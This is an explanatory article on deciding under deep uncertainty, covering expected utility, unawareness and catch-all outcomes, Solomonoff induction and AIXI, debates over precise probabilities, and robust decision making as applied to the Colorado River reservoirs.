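# Deciding under deep uncertainty: what a highly capable agent can calculate, and how to weigh outcomes it has not modelled

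## Expected utility, deep uncertainty and the outcomes a model leaves out

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a government or a computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will bring about. Under the standard rule, the agent lists the possible outcomes of each available act and gives each outcome a probability and a value. It then multiplies each outcome's probability by its value, adds up the products to get the act's expected utility, and chooses the act with the highest total. The rule requires a complete list of outcomes, which real agents seldom have. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about what an agent should do when its list is incomplete, and about whether an agent far more capable than any human could complete it.

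### Acts, states and outcomes

The textbook form of a decision problem is a table. The rows are the acts the agent can choose. The columns are possible states of the world that matter to the choice but that the agent does not control. Each cell holds the outcome of that row's act if that column's state is the true one.

The first table in *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson's philosophical study of reasoning with unknown possibilities, is based on an episode from Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests can release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, or leave things as they are, with all resources going into uprooting the cactus by hand. If she releases the moth and it eats the cactus, the cactus is eradicated. If the moth does not eat it, the cactus thrives and the release has wasted resources. If she does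 not release the moth, the cactus thrives whether or not the moth would have eaten it.

To get from the table to a choice, the agent needs numbers. The textbook chapter *Decision Problems* puts a utility in each cell, a number for how much the agent values that outcome, and a probability above each column. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

EU(*a*) = P(*s*₁) × U(*a*, *s*₁) + P(*s*₂) × U(*a*, *s*₂) + … + P(*s*ₙ) × U(*a*, *s*ₙ)

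where P(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what act *a* yields in that state, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. Suppose the conservationist values eradication at 10, a thriving pear at 0, and a thriving pear plus wasted resources at −2, and thinks the moth as likely as not to eat the cactus. Releasing it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4, against 0 for the status quo, so she should release it. The zero point is a matter of convenience, since adding the same amount to every utility changes no ranking. If several states lead to the same outcome, the agent can pool their probabilities and work with outcomes directly. The handbook entry *Decision Theory* states the rule in that form: weight each outcome's utility by its probability, then add.

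Her arithmetic is correct, but her table has no column for the case in which the moth starts attacking native plants and becomes a pest itself.

### Risk, uncertainty and an incomplete list

Suppose an agent wins a prize if it draws a red ball from an urn. If the urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, the probability of red is one half, and the agent can calculate the expected utility of a draw. If the urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, the agent knows the possible outcomes but has no obvious probability to assign to each. If the agent doesn't know what the urn contains, it may draw something other than a ball.

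Economists call a situation with known probabilities risk. In a 1921 book on the origin of profit, Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which cannot be measured. In the same year, John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* that some probabilities have no numerical value. He wrote in 1937 that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, but the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead are: "We simply do not know." Both men were concerned mainly with missing probabilities, and Knight never made clear whether an agent facing uncertainty knows what could happen. An urn with unknown contents poses a further problem, because an agent cannot attach even a rough probability to an outcome it has not listed.

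Deep uncertainty is the usual name for any situation beyond risk, where the probabilities, the model linking acts to outcomes, or the list of outcomes is unknown or disputed. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, prefer "severe uncertainty" and define it more broadly, to include doubt about the correct theory of rational choice and about the ethics of the situation. The popular terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" are less helpful than they seem, because Andreoletti and colleagues use "known unknowns" for cases that probability can measure, while others use it for cases where the list of outcomes is complete but the probabilities are missing.

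### Unawareness

An agent whose list of possible outcomes is incomplete is unaware of something. Schipper, an economist at the University of California, Davis, describes unawareness as a lack of conception, which differs from being sure that something will not happen. An agent that gives an event probability 0 has considered it and must give probability 1 to its not happening, whereas an agent that has never conceived of the event has no opinion either way. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) builds on the same idea by treating awareness of an event as the ability to distinguish between its happening and its not happening.

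Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, people in the early 1900s who had no access to the idea that space might be curved were unaware of that possibility. The conservationist, who knows what a pest is but never thought of the moth as one, was also unaware.

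An agent's list of possibilities can omit some or describe them too coarsely. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate both faults with a tenant who is thinking of buying a flat because the rent may go up. The tenant's table has one column for a higher rent and another for a rent that stays the same or falls. The tenant then realises that the landlord might sell, which fits neither column, and adds a new one, which Steele and Stefánsson call expansion. Next the tenant hears that the central bank may raise interest rates. A rate rise is compatible with everything already in the table, but it splits each outcome of buying into a cheaper and a more expensive version, which they call refinement. Awareness growth covers both and differs from ordinary learning, in which the agent finds out that a possibility already on its list is true. Coarseness is arguably harder to notice than omission, because a coarsely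 described outcome already has a utility, even though that number lumps together cases the agent cannot yet tell apart.

An agent can calculate expected utility correctly and still choose badly if its model leaves out an outcome. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) works through an old story about colonial India in which a governor pays a bounty for dead cobras and the locals start breeding cobras to collect it. In the paper's version, the governor is certain of a causal model in which the bounty leads to hunting and hunting leads to fewer snakes. He calculates a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he pays. Some of the farmed snakes escape, leaving the city with more cobras than before and the governor with an actual utility of −5. The extra cobras are an unmodelled outcome, one that an act can produce but the agent's model does not represent. This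 governor can at least notice his mistake and withdraw the bounty.

### The catch-all, and small and large worlds

An agent that suspects gaps in its list of outcomes can add a catch-all entry for "everything not on my list". Philosophers disagree about whether this entry makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that any agent can entertain a catch-all covering every other way the world might be. To say what its list leaves out, the agent would have to grasp every possibility, which by assumption it does not. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson rejects the argument that supposedly defective catch-alls force a change in orthodox probability theory, and holds that awareness growth consists in learning to make finer distinctions.

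The two sides disagree less about practical decisions than this suggests. Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest catch-all for possibilities that the agent cannot specify but thinks it may have left out. They compare it to the entry "some unusual road incident occurs" in the reasoning of someone deciding whether to cycle to work. People use vague entries like this all the time.

Adding the column can reverse a choice. Their main example is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might prefer to go ahead under every event she can list, yet decline because she expects the events she cannot list to be bad enough. She would still be maximising expected utility, using a table that includes the extra column.

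The distinction between small and large worlds applies the same difference to the whole problem. An agent is in a small world if it has all the relevant possibilities listed in advance, and in a large world if it does not. The terms go back to a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage, who obtained a small world from a larger one by ignoring some distinctions between states. *Making decisions in large worlds* illustrates the difference with two proverbs that Savage quoted. In a small world an agent can always look before it leaps, while in a large world there are bridges it cannot cross until it comes to them. In an example from *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds*, a manufacturer looking for the can design that uses the least tin is in a small world. An aircraft maker designing a flight control system is in a large one, because the operating conditions are too complex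 and uncertain to write out. One of the main disputes is whether an agent should still maximise expected utility in a large world.

### What "highly capable" can mean

A sufficiently intelligent agent might turn every large world into a small one, but how plausible this is depends on what its intelligence consists of.

More computation lets an agent work out what follows from the possibilities it already represents, but doesn't necessarily add new ones. The agents in *A partial-state space model of unawareness* make no logical errors about anything they are aware of, yet remain unaware of other things. A governor with a faster computer would have calculated the same −1 and −2, only sooner. Using computation to search for new possibilities may reveal some, since on Steele and Stefánsson's definition some unawareness is just a lack of reflection.

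More data helps when it can expose a gap in the agent's model, but the agent's own choices may prevent that. Halpern and colleagues describe an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. Every sunrise fits this belief, so a thousand more years of the same observations would not change it. Skipping the ritual once would refute the belief, but the tribe values a morning without the ritual at 0 and a morning with it at 9, so it never tries the experiment.

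Better hypotheses change which outcomes and options are on the list. A modern ecologist would include the moth that becomes a pest, and would also know of options that the conservationist never considered, such as a targeted chemical. This kind of capability matters most for unawareness, but it is also the hardest to certify, because the longer list looks as complete to the agent as the shorter one did.

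Theorists also study an idealised agent with no computational limits. It knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including any digit of π, and in some formal theories it considers every computable hypothesis from the start. No physical system is like this, but the idealisation helps separate the difficulties caused by limited computation from those that would remain even if computation were unlimited.

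### The gene-drive example

A gene drive is a genetic modification that passes to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of about half, so it can spread from a small release through a wild population. Suppose an agent can release one into a species of mosquito that carries malaria, and that nobody could undo the release. The alternative is to wait, which the agent values at 0. The figures below are invented for illustration.

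| Outcome of release | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drive works as intended | 0.90 | +10 | +9.0 |
| The drive does damage of a kind the agent foresaw | 0.09 | −20 | −1.8 |
| Catch-all: anything else | 0.01 | *v* | 0.01*v* |

The expected utility of release is 7.2 + 0.01*v*. If the agent ignores the last row, release is clearly better. If the agent includes it, the two options tie when *v* is −720, and the agent should wait if *v* is any lower. An outcome that bad would be 36 times worse than the worst one on the list, but the agent has little basis for dismissing it because it has no description of what it is valuing.

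Halpern and colleagues give a formula with the same structure for an agent that knows its model may be incomplete. The value of an act is the probability of a surprise times *v*\*, plus the probability of no surprise times the act's expected utility under the model. Here *v*\* is the agent's best guess at the value of a surprise. In their setting the agent keeps making choices after a surprise, with revised beliefs, so a surprise can be valuable because the agent learns from it. After an irreversible release, the agent may learn just as much but be unable to use what it has learned.

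The example simplifies in two ways. First, waiting has unlisted outcomes too, so *v* should be read as how much better or worse release would be than waiting if something unlisted happened. It could be positive, since some surprises are good. Second, the table allows for omitted possibilities but not for listed outcomes that are too coarse, so the +10 and the −20 may each combine futures that differ in value. For example, "works as intended" may cover both a future in which another insect takes the mosquito's place and one in which none does, and the agent has given both the same value.

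The tipping point is very sensitive to the catch-all's probability. If the two listed outcomes keep their ten-to-one ratio, the choice flips at about −65 when the catch-all rises to 0.1, and at about −7,265 when it falls to 0.001. So it matters whether the agent can shrink the 0.01 by thinking harder or finding out more, and whether it can know that the figure is 0.01 and not ten times larger or smaller. Even with that figure settled, the agent still has to decide what to do about *v*.

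Four views give different answers. The first holds that every outcome can have a precise probability, so the agent should put its best single estimates in the last row and calculate the sum. The second holds that probabilities apply only in small worlds, so the agent should instead look for a plan that has tolerable results across a wide range of futures. The third represents belief by a set of probabilities, so the agent should keep every distribution its evidence allows and compare releasing with waiting under all of them. The fourth holds that an agent that is missing too much should suspend judgment, because it has no grounds for ranking release above or below waiting, or for calling the two equally good.

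## The view that every outcome can be given a probability

Philosophers call the first of these views precise Bayesianism. On this view, the agent with the gene drive should act on its best guess at *v*, the value of the catch-all. If it keeps the catch-all's probability at 0.01 and guesses that *v* is −300, release is worth 7.2 − 3 = 4.2 and the agent should go ahead. If it guesses −1,000, release is worth 7.2 − 10 = −2.8 and the agent should wait. Defenders of this view know that the guess may be far off, but they hold that the agent has nothing better to act on, and that an agent without such numbers is liable to choose badly by its own standards.

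### Coherence arguments

The best-known support for the view comes from Savage, who derived probabilities from preferences in his 1954 book. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) sets out his system, which starts from the acts, states and outcomes of the decision table and adds an idealised agent's preferences among the acts. Savage's axioms require, for instance, that the agent can rank any two acts, and that when comparing them it ignores any states in which they have the same outcome. He proved that an agent whose preferences obey all the axioms ranks acts as if it were maximising expected utility, with a single probability distribution over the states. The agent's choices between bets reveal these probabilities. If the agent would rather bet on rain than on dry weather for the same prize, it must think rain more likely.

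The statistician Dennis Lindley argued that, because Bayesian probability follows from axioms, anyone who rejects it should say which axiom they don't accept. *On rereading Savage* (2021) responds to this challenge by reviewing the axioms for statisticians, few of whom learn them in their training.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had already argued for probabilities in another way, using a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the agent is certain to lose. Suppose the agent names a fair price for each of three tickets, each paying 1 if a different row of the gene-drive table comes true. It names 0.90 for "works as intended", 0.09 for "foreseen damage" and 0.05 for "anything else". A bookmaker sells it all three for 1.04. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent loses 0.04 whatever happens. If its prices added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from it instead. The agent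 avoids a certain loss only if its prices add up to exactly 1, as probabilities do.

The catch-all can have its own ticket here, because the bookmaker only has to check that neither of the other rows came true. So the argument constrains the catch-all's probability. But the tickets pay a fixed sum, so the argument doesn't help the agent with *v*. It also requires the agent to be willing to buy and sell at the same price, which someone who represents belief by a set of probabilities would refuse to do.

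Money pumps exploit preferences instead of prices. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges $20 for each swap, and after three swaps the candidate has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. A candidate who foresaw this could refuse one of the swaps, so Gustafsson rearranges the offers. First the candidate can pay a little to keep A for good. If they decline, they can take B, and if they decline that, they choose between A and C. They would choose C at the last step, so at the middle step they would take B, which they prefer to C. The first step is therefore a choice between taking B and paying a little to keep A. They still prefer A after the small payment, so they pay for a contract they could have kept for nothing.

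Gustafsson wants arguments of this kind for all the axioms behind expected utility. Completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them, matters most for unlisted outcomes. An agent that can't put a value on the catch-all may be unable to do either for release and waiting. *Decision Theory* points out that reason doesn't obviously demand completeness, for example by requiring an agent to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) discusses a similar choice between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer. Someone may have no preference between them and still have none after a small rise in the lawyer's salary, whereas someone who was indifferent would then prefer law.

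The money pump against such a person starts with the law career. They swap it for the clarinet, since they don't prefer the law. Then they swap the clarinet for a law career with slightly lower pay, since they have no preference there either. They now have a career they consider worse than the one they started with. But their preferences didn't require either swap. They could follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down, which would rule out the second swap.

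The main dispute is whether this policy is rational. *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on a principle called decision-tree separability, which says that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it has already passed up. The policy violates that principle. Gustafsson argues that agents who escape money pumps by sticking to a plan run into other problems. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, replies that money-pump conclusions aren't theorems, since they need substantive assumptions that may be false. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, also find that cases like the raised salary need not make rational choice impossible. The money pump does show that an agent with incomplete preferences has to keep track of its past choices, but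 that seems a modest requirement, and a designer could build it into a machine.

A larger difficulty for the first view is that all of these arguments start from a list of possibilities. Savage's agent is given every state and can rank every way of assigning outcomes to those states. The bookmaker's tickets cover a set of rows already drawn up, even if the last row is vague. Gustafsson's options are probability distributions over final outcomes, each of which describes everything the agent cares about, and the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. The conservationist who never thought of the moth as a pest could obey every axiom and still release it. Even after adding a catch-all, she can't use coherence to choose between her possible guesses for *v*, because −300 is as coherent as −1,000.

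### An agent that leaves nothing out

A defender can answer the first of these complaints by describing an agent whose list has no gaps. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of machine learning, did this for prediction in 1964. The agent receives a stream of data, which we can write as 0s and 1s, and has to predict what comes next. Solomonoff took as hypotheses all the computer programs that could predict such a stream, and gave a program of length ℓ bits the weight

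2^(−ℓ)

before any data arrive. This is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1.) The agent then predicts with the weighted average of all the programs, and adjusts their weights by how well each has predicted so far. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, put the same idea in terms of predictors: a mixture of every predictor whose probabilities some program can approach from below.

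A simpler hypothesis starts with more weight, but a modest amount of evidence can outweigh that advantage. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program with 1/1,048,576, so the shorter one is initially 1,024 times more probable. If the shorter program treats every bit as a fair coin toss and the longer one predicts each bit with certainty, the longer program's weight doubles relative to the shorter one's each time it is right. After 10 correct predictions they are level, and after 20 the longer program is ahead by 1,024 to 1. If it is wrong even once, its weight drops to zero.

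Solomonoff also proved that this method learns. Suppose the data come from a 10-bit program that predicts every bit with certainty. The average includes that program, so it always gives the true sequence a probability of at least 1/1,024. Each time the agent gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, its probability for the whole sequence so far falls by at least half. An eleventh halving would take that probability below 1/1,024, so the agent can be this badly wrong at most ten times, or twenty times for a 20-bit program.

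If the true process involves chance, the bound applies to the gap between the agent's probability and the true one. Write *M*ₜ for the probability the agent gives to a 1 at step *t*, and *μ*ₜ for the true probability. Then

expected total of (*M*ₜ − *μ*ₜ)² over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × ℓ

where ℓ is the length of the true program. That comes to about 3.5 for 10 bits and 6.9 for 20. Since the total is finite over an endless stream of data, the errors have to die away.

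The bound limits how many errors the agent makes, but not when it makes them or how much harm they do. An agent deciding whether to release a gene drive may face that kind of decision only once. The bound also depends on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent with this prior gives no probability to the assumption being false, so it is certain from the start that its predictions will eventually become accurate. Gordon Belot has argued that Bayesians in general cannot avoid this kind of certainty, even about problems that no method is likely to solve. Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, thinks this is a good argument against precise probabilities but does not extend straightforwardly to sets of them.

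In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. His theoretical agent, AIXI, repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Before each action, it considers every available plan for responding to whatever it might observe. It calculates each plan's expected total reward, discounting later rewards and taking a weighted average over all the programs that could be generating its experience. It then takes the first step of the best plan, updates the weights and plans again.

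Suppose that AIXI can press a button, and that only two programs fit everything it has seen. The 10-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing, and the 20-bit program predicts −2,000. Both predict 0 for leaving the button alone. The expected reward for pressing is (1,024 × 1 − 1 × 2,000) / 1,025, or about −0.95, so AIXI leaves it alone. If the possible loss were 500 instead, the expected reward would be about 0.51 and AIXI would press. In both cases, AIXI takes into account a possible loss it has never experienced. The governor in the cobra story couldn't do that, because his model didn't include farmed snakes.

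AIXI therefore hardly needs a catch-all, although some of its programs stop making predictions partway through, which leaves a little probability unassigned. A defender of precise probabilities can use AIXI to argue that an incomplete list is a limitation of particular agents, not a flaw in expected utility.

### An incomputable prior that depends on a language

No computer, however large, can run AIXI, because no algorithm can compute the universal prior exactly. An agent could run all the programs side by side and add up their contributions as they arrive. The total would rise towards the correct value, but the agent could never tell whether a program still running would add to it, because no general method can determine which programs will eventually produce an answer. Wyeth and Hutter note that no algorithm can even identify the programs whose predictions form a proper probability distribution.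 A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as they grow, and the agent never knows how far it is from the exact value.

Any version that a machine can run has to leave out some programs, for instance those above a certain length or running time. In the button example, a limit of 15 bits removes the 20-bit program, so the agent now expects a reward of 1 and presses. It could add an entry for "programs too long for me to consider", but this is the catch-all again. The agent can't calculate the combined weight of those programs, because that weight is part of the incomputable sum, and it doesn't know what rewards they predict.

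The prior has another problem that unlimited computing power would not solve. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In the version of the button example with a loss of 500, AIXI presses. But in a language with a short built-in command for sudden losses, the dangerous program might need only 10 bits and the harmless one 20. Pressing would then be worth about −499.5, so AIXI would not press, even though the evidence and the possible rewards are the same.

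The usual defence is that any general-purpose language can imitate any other. If a translator between two languages takes *c* bits, switching languages lengthens the shortest version of any program by at most *c* bits and lowers its weight by a factor of at most 2^*c*. This is a good defence for prediction, because the switch adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, which matter less as data accumulate. It is much weaker for an agent that has to act now, since even a 20-bit translator allows the weights to change by a factor of about a million.

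Acting may not produce the data that would correct a bad choice of language, either. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that some languages give AIXI a prior under which it will follow almost any policy, as long as its expected reward stays reasonable. The prior makes AIXI expect that the first departure from the policy would bring the worst possible rewards forever, so AIXI never departs from it and never learns whether that is true. It is in the same position as the tribe that won't skip its ritual before dawn, even though it has considered every computable hypothesis rather than just one. A defender could ask for a "natural" language without such traps, but there is no agreed test of which languages are natural.

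### Unawareness as more uncertainty

Real agents have to choose knowing that their lists of possible outcomes are incomplete, but several defenders of precise probabilities think that this changes very little. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue for this view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a working paper on whether the far future should dominate our most important choices. A later version appeared in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They begin with an example that seems to count against them. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future would probably not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution, and might have paid to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. We may be overlooking considerations that are just as important.

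Greaves and MacAskill give three reasons for keeping the usual framework anyway. First, an agent whose outcomes are too coarse might choose differently if it could divide them further, but it might also choose differently if it learned which state was the true one. Not knowing the true state doesn't make its choice irrational, and they see no reason to treat coarseness differently. Second, an agent that suspects it has left out whole possibilities can add a catch-all. Third, if the agent has overlooked a better option than any on its list, its ranking of the listed options still stands. They accept that unawareness should affect which numbers are reasonable, but deny that it calls for a different kind of analysis.

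Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from the need to act. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) quotes a passage in which he concedes that humans can't produce precise probabilities, but says that when the moment comes "we still have to cash out our uncertainty". Putting off a decision or gathering more information is itself a choice with consequences. If an agent has no idea whether surprises will raise or lower its estimate, Soares would have it keep the estimate and expect it to move around more. An agent that took this advice about the gene drive would treat *v* as 0, keep the figure of 7.2 for release, and be ready to revise it.

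The argument from having to act doesn't show that an agent has a reason to pick a particular value of *v* before it chooses. Whether the agent releases the drive or waits, an observer can always find some value of *v* that would justify what it did, even if the agent had no such reason. DiGiovanni, a researcher who argues for suspending judgment in such cases, makes this point in reply to Soares.

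DiGiovanni also rejects Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with ordinary uncertainty. An agent that doesn't know whether a drive will prevent a thousand cases of malaria or ten thousand can say exactly what it is weighing up, whereas a catch-all is only a label for outcomes the agent hasn't specified. The medieval donor could have added "benefits I haven't thought of" to the list, but would still have had no grounds for valuing them at 10 instead of 10,000. Someone who cares about everything an act will ever cause, as DiGiovanni's altruists do, needs a much more detailed description. The objection has less force for ordinary choices. A cyclist can put a sensible value on "some unusual road incident", because plenty of people have had one.

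The universal prior doesn't close this gap, because it supplies only probabilities. AIXI doesn't have to work out how good an outcome is, because it receives rewards and every program on its list predicts them. Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI to agents with other goals by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function over histories, which are sequences of the agent's actions and observations. That still leaves out whatever the agent never observes. If it cares about people who catch malaria after its sensors have failed, it has to work out which parts of a program's computation represent those people, and nothing in the program labels them. Two programs could predict identical observations forever and still differ in how many people fall ill. An agent could therefore have the right weight for every program covered by the catch-all and still have no figure for *v*.

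### What it would mean to approximate the ideal

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gives probably the best reply a precise Bayesian can make. According to DiGiovanni, Greenblatt grants that we aren't idealised Bayesian agents but denies that this makes precise expected value the wrong standard. In chess, the complete tree of possible games determines which moves are best, even though no computer can search all of it, and chess programs improve by searching more of it. Similarly, a real agent could be aiming at the ideal agent's verdict on the gene drive, even if it can only get closer to it.

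For that to guide a choice, an agent needs some idea of what counts as nearer. It can't just mean having probabilities close to the ideal agent's. Suppose that *v* is −1,000 and the ideal agent gives the catch-all a probability of 0.01. Release is then worth −2.8. A real agent might give the catch-all 0.005, half a percentage point less, and keep the two listed outcomes in their ten-to-one ratio. It would then value release at about +2.2 and wrongly release the drive.

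Thinking of more possibilities does not always help either. Suppose the agent has missed two considerations, a benefit that would add 3 to the expected utility of release and a harm that would subtract 12. With both included, release is worth 7.2 + 3 − 12 = −1.8. If the agent discovers only the benefit, its estimate rises from 7.2 to 10.2, which is further from the right answer even though its list of considerations is more complete. A chess program can play thousands of games to check whether a deeper search has improved its results, but an agent deciding whether to release a gene drive has no such test.

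One could say instead that a method approximates the ideal if it leads to better decisions on average. DiGiovanni objects that taking an average requires deciding how much each kind of decision problem counts, and critics of precise probabilities doubt that we can justify a precise set of such weights. Even if the ideal is the right standard, *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* points out that theories of ideal rationality don't straightforwardly imply that non-ideal agents should assign explicit probabilities. A limited agent might match the ideal agent's choices more often by following a good rule of thumb.

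The comparison with an ideal agent may also fail because the two agents can't have the same evidence. Daoust argues that measuring yourself against an ideal counterpart requires imagining one with the same relevant information as you, and that this is sometimes impossible. Unawareness seems to be such a case, because a real agent knows that it has overlooked important things before and is probably doing so now. An agent that overlooks nothing can't have that evidence about itself, so the real agent can't learn from its verdict how to respond to that evidence.

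The agent needs a limit on its error that is smaller than the gap between its options. In the gene-drive case, if it values release at 7.2 and waiting at 0, it needs grounds for thinking that the ideal figure for release is less than 7.2 away from its estimate. It might get a weaker, probabilistic assurance by forecasting its own changes of mind. Suppose it expects further thought to leave its estimate unchanged on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that its estimate will end up at or below zero is then at most 1 in 10. If the standard deviation is 7.2, the upper bound rises to 1 in 2. Such a bound gives "approximate" a definite meaning. An agent with a long record of similar decisions could estimate the standard deviation from how much its views have shifted before, but an agent releasing its first gene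 drive would have to guess.

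## The view that probabilities stop at small worlds and plans should be robust

The second view would spare the agent that guess. Its defenders accept expected utility as the right rule for small worlds. They think an agent in a large world has no sound way to get the numbers the rule needs, and that inventing them only makes the agent feel better informed. In their view, it should prefer a plan that is tolerable in most futures to one that is best only in the likeliest.

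### The small-world argument

Savage unexpectedly supports this view. Taken literally, "look before you leap" would require people to compare every possible policy for the rest of their lives, in every possible state of the world, and to pick one now. Savage called this ridiculous, and added that we can't even plan a picnic that way. He thought people manage by cutting a problem down until they can survey all of it, but admitted he had no general rule for where to cut.

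The economist Ken Binmore develops this reservation in his book *Rational Decisions* (2009), and *Making decisions in large worlds* treats it as a reason to look beyond Bayesian theory altogether. Binmore asks why an agent should want its beliefs to be consistent. In a small world, it can imagine every piece of evidence it might receive, work out what it would believe in each case, and adjust its answers until they fit together. The resulting probabilities have some authority because the agent has already considered every surprise. In a large world it can't do this, and when evidence arrives that its model didn't allow for, it would be stubborn to stay consistent with its old beliefs.

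John Kay, an economist, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, make a broader case in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). One of their examples is the 2011 raid on a house in Pakistan where American intelligence officers thought Osama bin Laden might be living. The officers' estimates of the probability ranged from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent. President Obama called it fifty-fifty, which Kay and King take to mean that he didn't know. They advise decision-makers to ask what is going on, settle on the most convincing account, and choose a plan that would survive that account being wrong. The raid suggests that this advice is easy to follow when the choice doesn't depend on the exact probability, as would be the case if the raid was worth attempting at 30 per cent as well as at 95.

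Kay and King also argue that no one can give a probability to something truly new. "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel," they write, in a passage quoted in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025). This seems right when the invention is described as a wheel. But someone dragging a sledge could have thought it fairly likely that people would one day find an easier way to move heavy loads, so the argument doesn't rule out giving a probability to a vague catch-all.

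Together these arguments weaken the case for precise probabilities in a large world, but they don't show that an agent would do better without them, because that depends on what it would use instead.

### Robust decision making

The most developed alternative is robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, devised around 2000. One of them, Lempert (2019), describes it in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* as using computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

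The method is a loop, which RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* divides into four steps. Analysts and decision-makers first set out the goals, the candidate plans and the main uncertainties. A computer model then runs every plan through many plausible futures. Next, the analysts look for features shared by the futures in which a plan fails. The decision-makers can then design a better plan and start the loop again with it, or decide that protection against those futures would cost too much. They stop when they have a plan they consider robust.

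An early study by David Robalino and Lempert, published in 2000, compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe the study in *Tough enough?*, their philosophical assessment of the method. Robalino and Lempert simulated a varied population of energy users whose decisions affected the economy and each other. Data fixed some of the model's inputs but only put limits on others, which left far too many combinations to run, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if users differed in their preferences and either the new technology became cheaper as it spread or people learned about it by adopting it. In the method's last step, analysts search the combinations they left out for counterexamples.

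A much larger application has just shaped a decision about how to manage the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. The rules for its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, expects a drier river, but scientists don't agree on how likely each possible flow is. The bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes how it compared the candidate plans without such probabilities. The bureau combined 400 sequences of river flow with 3 starting reservoir levels to make 1,200 futures, then simulated each plan in all of them from 2027 to 2060.

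The Bureau then scored each plan by the percentage of futures in which it met a goal. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. That level is 10 feet above the lowest at which its dam can generate power. An algorithm also identified the feature of the river's flow that best separated success from failure. For a plan called Supply Driven, the warning sign was a ten-year drought with an average flow below 11.9 million acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) The worst ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, so a repeat would probably take the lake below 3,500 feet. Planners can use this result without knowing the probability of such a drought. The Bureau and its partners produced more than 100 analyses of this kind, covering 17 resources such as water deliveries, electricity and fish.

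None of the plans was safe in every future. Even unprecedented cuts in deliveries might not stabilise the reservoirs in the driest ones, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). The final proposal, in July 2026, was a ten-year framework. It sets outer limits, such as annual releases from Lake Powell of 5 to 12 million acre-feet, and leaves the detailed rules to be rewritten about every two years. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced the framework's adoption in August. This flexibility suits an uncertain river, but it is also a political result of the failure of the seven states that share the water to agree on anything longer.

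### Regret and "good enough"

The Colorado scores count each future as a pass or a failure, so missing a goal by an inch counts the same as missing it by 50 feet. Robalino and Lempert instead used regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. The minimax-regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In this invented example, the regrets are in brackets.

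| | Good future | Middling future | Bad future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 (0) | 20 (20) | −50 (60) | 60 |
| Plan B | 60 (40) | 40 (0) | 10 (0) | 40 |

Plan A loses 50 in the bad future, where the best available result is 10, so its regret there is 60. Plan B's largest regret is 40, in the good future, so the rule selects B. It would select B even if the agent had excellent evidence that the good future was likely. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, plan A has an expected utility of 54 and plan B has 46.

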